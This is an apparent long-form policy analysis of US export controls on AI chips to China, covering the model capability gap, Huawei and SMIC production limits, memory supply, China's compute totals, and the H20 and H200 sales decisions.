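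The objection is stronger when it concerns a fixed level of ability. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years. A country with few chips can then afford it, even if its rival has a better one by that time. Denial can therefore delay a particular dangerous capability, but it probably cannot keep China from getting it eventually.

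### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

Tests that measure the lag in time mostly put Chinese models four to eight months behind. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, similar to an OpenAI model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading models with downloadable weights, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

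The gap between American and Chinese AI models can look very small on test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*).

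Models with very different abilities can get similar scores if a test is too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 was rated 460 points higher than DeepSeek, which on CAISI's scale means it had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

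CAISI is part of the US government, which is a party to the contest, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. In the spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI reported a widening gap, while an index from the private company Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady.

Rankings change quickly as new models are released. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the leading public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. Tom's Hardware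 reported an estimate that China's lag could reach nine months if defenses against distillation hold.

### From better models to national power

The third link is easiest to test in cyber operations, because evaluators can measure directly how well a model attacks computers. The July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models. In one test, the models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

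In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of theirs. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected targets. But they show that a lag of some months can mean a large difference in what a model can do, and that the weaker model may already be able to break into poorly defended companies' networks.

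The military link has much less evidence behind it. Feith cited a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army had bought servers made by Super Micro, an American company that builds them with Nvidia chips. Both universities were already on the Entity List. The purchases suggest that institutions with ties to the army want this hardware and can sometimes get it. They don't show whether the army itself used the chips, what the work was, or whether anyone assembled enough chips to train a leading model.

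China's army may not need many chips. It could download a Chinese model for free and run it on a few servers, and Beijing could give it priority for whatever chips the country has. Civilian companies would probably run short long before the army did.

Feith's examples of AI in war were Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. Both operations combined good intelligence with precise weapons, and Feith did not argue that either depended on a frontier model. The military case for denying chips therefore rests mostly on what later systems might do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, predicts that AI will affect deterrence, the resources behind national power and governments' understanding of events. OpenAI has an interest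 in governments believing this, and the forecast does not establish how much a seven-month lead would matter.

Speed of adoption matters too. If an army takes two years to put new software into service, a model that is seven months ahead gives it little advantage over a rival that adopts its own immediately. Amodei similarly worried that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses of the technology.

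The evidence that a chip shortage in China gives American AI companies an economic lead is mixed. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The shortage may be one reason, but most of the six also give their best models away, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese models. Customers also care about price, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Anyone can download the model's weights, so an American company can run it on American chips. A chip shortage in China therefore limits what Chinese companies can earn from serving such models themselves much more than it limits how widely the models spread.

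### Why the pace of progress matters

A lead of seven months would mean little in most industries. Whether it matters in AI depends on how much changes in seven months and whether the country behind can copy it. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, organized the debate around three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, they valued export controls very differently:

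| AI progress | Catching up | Value of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches superintelligence | Hard | Very high; tighten them as far as Washington can enforce them |
| Reaches superintelligence | Easy | Some, to buy time; almost none if China has its own supply of computing power |
| Levels off | Hard | Useful for slowing China, provided they do not obstruct American sales elsewhere |
| Levels off | Easy | Low; they may even hinder the spread of American systems |

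Sullivan called the decision to sell H200s to China "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the article's framework to defend the decision. It argued that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only American chips could produce it, but that AI scaling had apparently hit a wall and models were becoming commodities. In that case, strict controls would make American suppliers lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese ones, in exchange for a lead of little value.

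Later progress has undercut the claim about a wall, which Brookings published in late February 2026. By the beginning of May, CAISI had rated GPT-5.5 about 260 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a few months earlier. That gap corresponds to about four times the odds of solving a given task, and stronger models have since been released. The conditional part of the Brookings argument is still sound, because rapid progress does not by itself make a lead decisive.

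The lead-time formula assumes that usable compute grows equally fast on both sides, so the leader stays the same distance ahead. Amodei's lasting advantage requires the leader's usable compute to grow faster because it is ahead. If American labs' better models sped up their research enough to raise their g to 20 while China's stayed at 13, a 16-fold advantage would become almost 25-fold after a year and 38-fold after two. Chinese developers also report that their models are speeding up research, so they would share some of this effect, and distillation would give them more. But running thousands of AI researchers takes chips, which is the best reason to think that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research.

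If progress of this kind is even reasonably likely, denial has a practical advantage as a hedge, because Washington can approve a refused sale later but cannot take back a chip that will run for years in a Chinese data center. Denial can also have lasting effects, though, if it persuades Chinese customers to pay for a chip industry of their own.

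## Whether denial slows China or speeds up its own chip industry

Critics of denial argue that it speeds up China's own chip industry. Export controls leave Chinese AI companies short of chips, so they buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Those sales pay for better designs and new factories, and the new customers find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. In time, the critics argue, Chinese chips will become good and plentiful enough to replace American ones. The United States could then no longer hold China back by withholding chips, and its companies would have lost a large market.

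Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. They also argue that extra customers can't help Huawei much, because it lacks the best chipmaking machines, loses many chips to defects and cannot get enough memory. Much of the dispute is about whether demand or supply limits Chinese production. A new customer raises Huawei's output right away only if Huawei has spare capacity. Otherwise, the new customer can raise output only later, by making investment more profitable.

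Chinese companies have turned to domestic suppliers. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The forecast was based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and came as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed. Morgan Stanley thought that market could reach $67 billion by 2030. Smaller Chinese designers are growing too. Cao (2026), in *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*, described Moore Threads and Hygon as competing to meet demand left unmet by the controls.

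It is also true that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. TSMC manufactured an early version of Huawei's Ascend AI chip until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access. But Chinese technology companies kept buying from Nvidia throughout this period, so the controls probably changed these companies' incentives much more than the government's.

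### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei's newest processors come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI put SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density TSMC achieves for Nvidia's latest chips.

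Defects are a bigger problem for large chips than for small ones. If they are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that have none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimeters would yield only 12% for an AI processor of 800.

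This probably explains the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026. It has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the previous year's Ascend 910C had two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 35% of the smaller dies would be usable, compared with about 18% of the larger ones. The drawback is that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C.

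Even so, SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A standard wafer fits about 140 dies of the 950's size, and about 50 of them would work at a 35% yield. One third of SMIC's capacity would then be enough to make 6 million chips a year, four times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. Huawei is also building three factories of its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Geopolitechs.

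High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the December 2024 restrictions, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for the year, broken down by type of memory, shows how the company is coping:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 |
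| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Half use a slower type, which is fast enough to process a user's question but slows down generating the answer, because the chip must then fetch the model's weights repeatedly. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative, so the exact mix is uncertain.

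The table is good evidence that supply is the tighter limit. A company short of customers would have little reason to build its highest-volume chip around worse memory. Huawei also acknowledged in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Some of Huawei's earlier growth came from chips made abroad. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Its 2025 Ascend sales therefore reflect both its success at getting around the controls and the strength of China's own industry.

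### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The best-known comparison dates from December 2025, when President Trump had just approved sales of the H200. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the TPP of each chip on the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by the number they might make. He ran the calculation twice, once with the higher public estimates of Huawei's production and once with double those numbers. Epoch AI's later estimates are based on memory supply:

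| Year | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 chips, 5% of Nvidia's computing power | 800,000 chips |
| 2026 | 1 million, under 3% | 2 million, 4% | 1.5 million, under 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million, 1% | 4 million, 2% | |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but their total computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. McGuire assumed that Nvidia's unit sales would grow only 2.25-fold in that time, but that its chips would improve much faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and should be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

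McGuire called his high case very aggressive, but by Epoch AI's count it was right for 2025. The US Commerce Department had predicted only 200,000 Chinese AI chips that year. Both underestimates are reasons to distrust confident forecasts of Chinese production. The conclusion about computing power held up better. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the computing power of Huawei's chips would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

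Other estimates are lower. In Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1–2% of American production. That percentage has a larger denominator because it counts all American chips, including Google's.

All these figures use the chips' advertised speed, which makes Huawei's chips look better than they are in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

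Huawei has since sped up its plans, saying in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and would be twice as powerful as the 950. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) also reported that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", which at 384 chips each would contain about 384,000 chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive at linking many weaker chips this way, but Huawei has not published enough data on its largest systems for anyone to judge them.

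An earlier design does not give Huawei more memory, however. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If the 960 let Huawei get twice as much computing power from each gigabyte throughout 2027, its output would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also split the gap that would remain with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

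gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

This is about 200 for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 for 2028 (11 × 9). China's memory makers are expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. By 2028, the machines SMIC cannot buy will matter almost as much as memory.

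Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips fetch data. The total bandwidth of the chips it makes with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often determines how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers, so Huawei's chips may become useful for running models for Chinese customers well before Huawei can supply the largest training clusters.

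The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI calculated that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but more than twice all the computing power available to China in late 2026. Huawei would end American leverage if it made enough chips for Chinese customers, even if it made far fewer than Nvidia.

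### Winning the home market while falling behind abroad

Huawei said in February 2026 that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales, which could only have been true within China. Such claims can sound like proof that the controls failed, but Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise while its share of the world's computing power falls. Suppose one unit is a fixed amount of new computing power:

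| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips sold in China | 1 | 2 |
| American chips sold in China | 3 | 0 |
| American chips sold elsewhere | 20 | 60 |
| Chinese chips' share of the Chinese market | 25% | 100% |
| Chinese chips' share of the world total | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Total new computing power in China | 4 | 2 |

The Chinese chipmakers double their output, but Chinese AI companies get half as much new computing power as before. The chipmakers take over their home market mostly because the American chips disappear from it.

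Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, found that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data. China received 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its chips were weaker on average.

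Market shares measured in money can also mislead because a dollar doesn't buy the same performance from every chipmaker. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Huawei's chip provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The home market matters to the backfire argument because it provides revenue and users. Denial is most likely to have helped Huawei in software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with leading AI companies, whose engineers pushed its chips to their limits and exposed faults. Chinese labs now have a strong reason to help Huawei improve CANN in the same way. This kind of learning requires far less memory than mass production, and Huawei can apply it to every later chip. Epoch AI thinks the process has only just begun and notes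 that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

### China's total computing power

The best recent estimate of China's total AI computing power is 4.6 million H100 equivalents in late 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. The estimate, from an Institute for Progress study reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100 equivalents rented abroad. American designs would supply about two-thirds of the 2027 total, and Chinese designs would supply the remaining 3 million or so.

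An earlier count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was lower, giving China 2.5 million, or about an eighth of a world total of 20 million. ChinaTalk also tried working backward from demand, which required a lot of guesswork. For example, it put business use in China at 50,000 H100 equivalents but thought anything from 20,000 to 70,000 was possible.

China's own count of its AI computing capacity was 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The newspaper did not say how many bits each number uses, but if the count assumes 16-bit numbers, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. An official count of data centers in China would leave out chips rented abroad and probably many smuggled ones, so it is compatible with the higher estimate.

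The official figure rose 146% in a year, so China's computing power has grown quickly despite denial. But denial has kept Chinese companies from buying as much computing power as they probably would have, while American companies expanded from a much larger base. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

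### How the shortage affects Chinese labs

In its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2, DeepSeek said access to computing power was its biggest constraint. The shortage has reportedly delayed Zhipu's models. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, demand nearly reached the limit of its servers, and it paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

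Chinese labs have partly adapted to the chip shortage. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Graylin (2026) called the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis" because labs had reorganized their work around it, though they still wanted more advanced chips.

A shortage alone does not show that the controls caused it. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon has said it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027, even though no export control applies to its purchases in the United States. Some Chinese labs are also short of money. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan listed both capital and computing power as constraints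 on the whole Chinese industry.

Spending figures do not show whether chip supply or AI revenue limits Chinese companies more. Researchers affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected that China would spend $220 billion on AI in 2026 and the United States $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). McGuire argued that Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips. But companies that earn less from AI would also spend less on it, even if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

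Money is probably not the main limit for the largest companies. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, and Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026, although Nvidia sells them mainly for gaming and design. Companies that lacked money would not buy substitutes on this scale. For a startup such as Zhipu, a shortage of money is harder to separate from a shortage of chips, since a lab that lacks the chips to serve more customers can't earn the money to buy more.

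### What would settle the causal question

Ideally, researchers would compare Chinese investment in AI chips, and the number of working chips produced, before and after each American export rule. If denial speeds up the industry, both should rise faster than before once a rule blocks imports, and fall back when sales reopen. If the supply of chipmaking machines and memory is the limit, output should follow deliveries of those, whatever happens to chip imports.

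The effect of denying China chips is hard to isolate by comparing its chip industry before and after the October 2022 controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, so Chinese demand for AI chips would have soared anyway. The controls also covered both chips and chipmaking equipment, which created customers for Huawei while making it harder for the company to supply them. A before-and-after comparison would show the combined effect of the two restrictions. Washington could in principle allow more chip sales while keeping the controls on equipment and memory, or do the reverse, and the two policies would have very different effects on Huawei.

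Some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened without any controls, because large buyers have good reasons to want an alternative to one expensive supplier. Google can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet it also designs its own, and McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 production equaled 34% of Nvidia's in computing power. Chinese companies would also have wanted an alternative, though probably not enough to put up with the faults of CANN, Huawei's chip software.

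After H200 sales reopened in January 2026, Beijing reportedly told companies to limit Nvidia chips to their overseas operations, and shipments stalled, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's sales kept growing. Because of Beijing's reported limits, the episode is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would choose if both governments let them. But it suggests that Washington cannot remove the incentive to buy Chinese chips just by lifting its own restrictions. Defenders of denial can cite this as proof that Beijing always wanted self-reliance, while critics can answer that years of American controls made Beijing more determined to achieve it.

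Selling China enough chips to take customers from Huawei would also have a strategic drawback, because Washington would be closing much of the present gap in computing power to keep China from catching up later. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei's LogicFolding technique is the clearest sign that denial has redirected Chinese research. SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, so Huawei plans to stack them in layers. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for joining the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not plan to use the method in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked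 chips in 2028, with much smaller transistors.

Chinese toolmakers could loosen the supply limit sooner. American Affairs (2026) argued that China was already ascendant in chipmaking equipment and that this would dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade. SMIC's continued reliance on older methods suggests that the claim is premature for the most advanced chips. But if the toolmakers succeed, Huawei will already have the orders and experienced users it gained while Nvidia was shut out.

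The next two years should provide better evidence, because CXMT is expected to more than triple its production of HBM wafers by 2028. If Huawei uses the extra memory to make more chips and still sells all of them, then supply was its main limit during the years when denial increased demand the most. If it has spare memory and too few buyers, especially after Nvidia's chips become easier to get, then the customers it gained because of the controls mattered more than current production figures suggest.

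## The case for selling to China, and the test of the H20 and H200

People who want to sell AI chips to China usually make several arguments. They say that the revenue pays for American research, that each sale takes a customer from Huawei, and that developers who write for Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, which gives Washington leverage it can use later. These arguments depend on different assumptions, and acting on one can undermine another. The US government's changing policy on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, has provided some evidence on all of them.

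### Revenue for research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has made the revenue argument most directly. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argued that the American market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so Nvidia and its competitors need customers everywhere. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge.

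This argument works only if sales to China bring in money that Nvidia could not earn elsewhere and Nvidia's research is short of money. The company's results in early 2026 made both doubtful. Its revenue grew 73% in a quarter with no H200 revenue from China, and it forecast growth of about 77% for the next quarter, assuming that China's data centers would again buy nothing.

Whether a sale to China brings in extra money depends on whether the chip already exists. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had about 950,000 unsold H200s in March 2026. Few other customers wanted them. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 together had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the whole stock would have brought in about $26 billion, less than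 3% of the $1 trillion in newer chips that Nvidia expected to sell through 2027.

Making new H200s, however, uses memory, packaging and factory time that Nvidia needs for better chips. IFP calculated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s for American customers. This is a worst case, since it assumes memory makers can't expand supply at all. But Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its next generation of chips in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, so the two do compete for capacity. The revenue argument would be much stronger if American demand slumped and Nvidia had idle capacity.

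### Customers for Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. He repeated this to Congress under oath on December 1, 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Nvidia gains if Congress agrees, but others with no chips to sell make the same case. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argued that exports move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones. It noted that Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia products in September 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, which suggests that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted.

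The case for selling to China depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones. But as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a company can buy H200s without canceling a Huawei order. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) therefore predicted that sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry. It also predicted that Beijing would use purchasing rules to protect Huawei's sales, whatever Washington did.

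Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, thought the tactic would work best alongside tighter controls on chipmaking tools, so that Huawei would lose both customers and equipment. ASML makes some of the most important tools, and the Dutch government might well ask why ASML should give up Chinese sales while Nvidia resumes them.

### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

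CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, has libraries and tools built up over years, and the most widely used frameworks for building AI models support it directly. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is built around its own framework, MindSpore. ITIF argued that moving from one to the other causes expensive delays, so developers who have switched to Huawei may not want to switch back.

Keeping Chinese engineers on CUDA is a more plausible reason to sell than revenue, because even a modest number of chips could do it. But the sales matter only if those engineers would otherwise stop using CUDA, and many Chinese labs already use it on chips they bought before the controls, smuggled in or rented abroad.

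How easily Chinese developers can leave Nvidia also depends on whether they are training models or running them for users. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Training is harder to move, and Chinese labs are still thought to train their best models on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's hold is therefore probably weakening first in running models for users, which may account for most future demand for chips.

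### Dependence as leverage

The Trump administration's case for selling combined several of these arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Brookings described the H200 plan as one in which Chinese companies would come to depend on good but older Nvidia chips, fail to develop their own, and always stay behind.

Licenses give Washington a practical way to use that dependence. Phillips-Robins pointed out that the Commerce Department can set the number of chips and an expiry date for a license, and can revoke it at any time. The department could hold back each shipment until Beijing made progress on an issue such as rare earth exports.

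That threat works only if the buyer needs more chips, has no good substitute and believes that Washington might stop selling. Even then, it applies only to future deliveries. The buyer must also be willing to become dependent. Liu, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, argued that Beijing buys chips to learn from them and intends to build its own as soon as it can. If so, China will stop buying, and the leverage will end, at about the time its own chips become good enough. Sullivan said the H200 decision was "handing away our advantage".

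A deeper problem with combining the arguments is that Washington can use its leverage only by stopping sales or threatening to. If it stops them, Nvidia loses the revenue, Huawei gets the customers, and developers learn why they should not depend on CUDA, so the leverage is hard to use a second time.

### The H20

The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance, but its high memory bandwidth makes it good at running models. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s when counting only arithmetic performance.

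When DeepSeek's models became popular in early 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more H20s to run them. Supporters of engagement want this kind of dependence. Washington began requiring a license for the chip in April and relented in July.

By then Beijing had changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, and state media called it unsafe and outdated, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Chinese government also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. Brookings reported that Nvidia sold no H20s after Washington's reversal and stopped making them.

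Brookings concluded that the episode taught Chinese officials that American suppliers were unreliable. If Chinese companies learned to build good models on the H200, Washington might cut off that chip too. But Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei anyway. Brookings compared Beijing's policy to the way China kept out Visa and Mastercard from the early 2000s. Chinese shops had to use a worse domestic payment network, UnionPay, until it became as good as the foreign ones. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024.

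If American unreliability was the main cause, a steadier policy from the start might have kept China dependent for longer. But if Beijing was following the UnionPay model, it would have restricted Nvidia anyway once Huawei had chips to sell. The timing somewhat favors the first explanation, because Beijing acted within months of the American ban, though Huawei's chips were also improving that year.

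Washington reportedly eased its restrictions on the H20 in return for better access to Chinese minerals. But that leverage came from lifting a ban, so the deal is little evidence of whether Washington can gain leverage by selling freely from the start.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 is nearly six times as powerful. IFP estimated that it had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. A month earlier, Trump had refused to allow sales of a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved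 H200 shipments to China*.

BIS set out the terms in January 2026. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to show that the sale meets these conditions:

- **Performance:** The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800.
- **American supply:** The sale will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
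- **Volume:** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment there, before export.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer screens its own customers and keeps prohibited users from renting the chips remotely. The exporter also has to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

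Without the certification, BIS goes back to a presumption of denial.

The volume condition sets a percentage but no number of chips. IFP estimated from past sales that it would allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s, while *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) says it could allow as many as 2 million. The cap also has little to do with how much computing power American companies are adding, because most of them now buy newer chips.

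The government collects its 25% charge through a tariff, not through the BIS rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips first enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then continue to China. ITIF supported the sales but opposed the charge because it takes money that Nvidia could spend on research. Chinese officials reportedly worried that this route would let someone tamper with the chips on American soil, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

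### Approved, sold and delivered

After the United States licenses a sale, the customer still has to place an order, Nvidia has to supply the chips, and a laboratory has to test them. The Chinese government then has to let the chips into the country, which turned out to be the hardest step.

Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January Beijing reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, and in March Huang said that Nvidia had approval from both governments. But customers held back after further guidance from Beijing. By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, but Brookings reported that none had been sold to a Chinese company.

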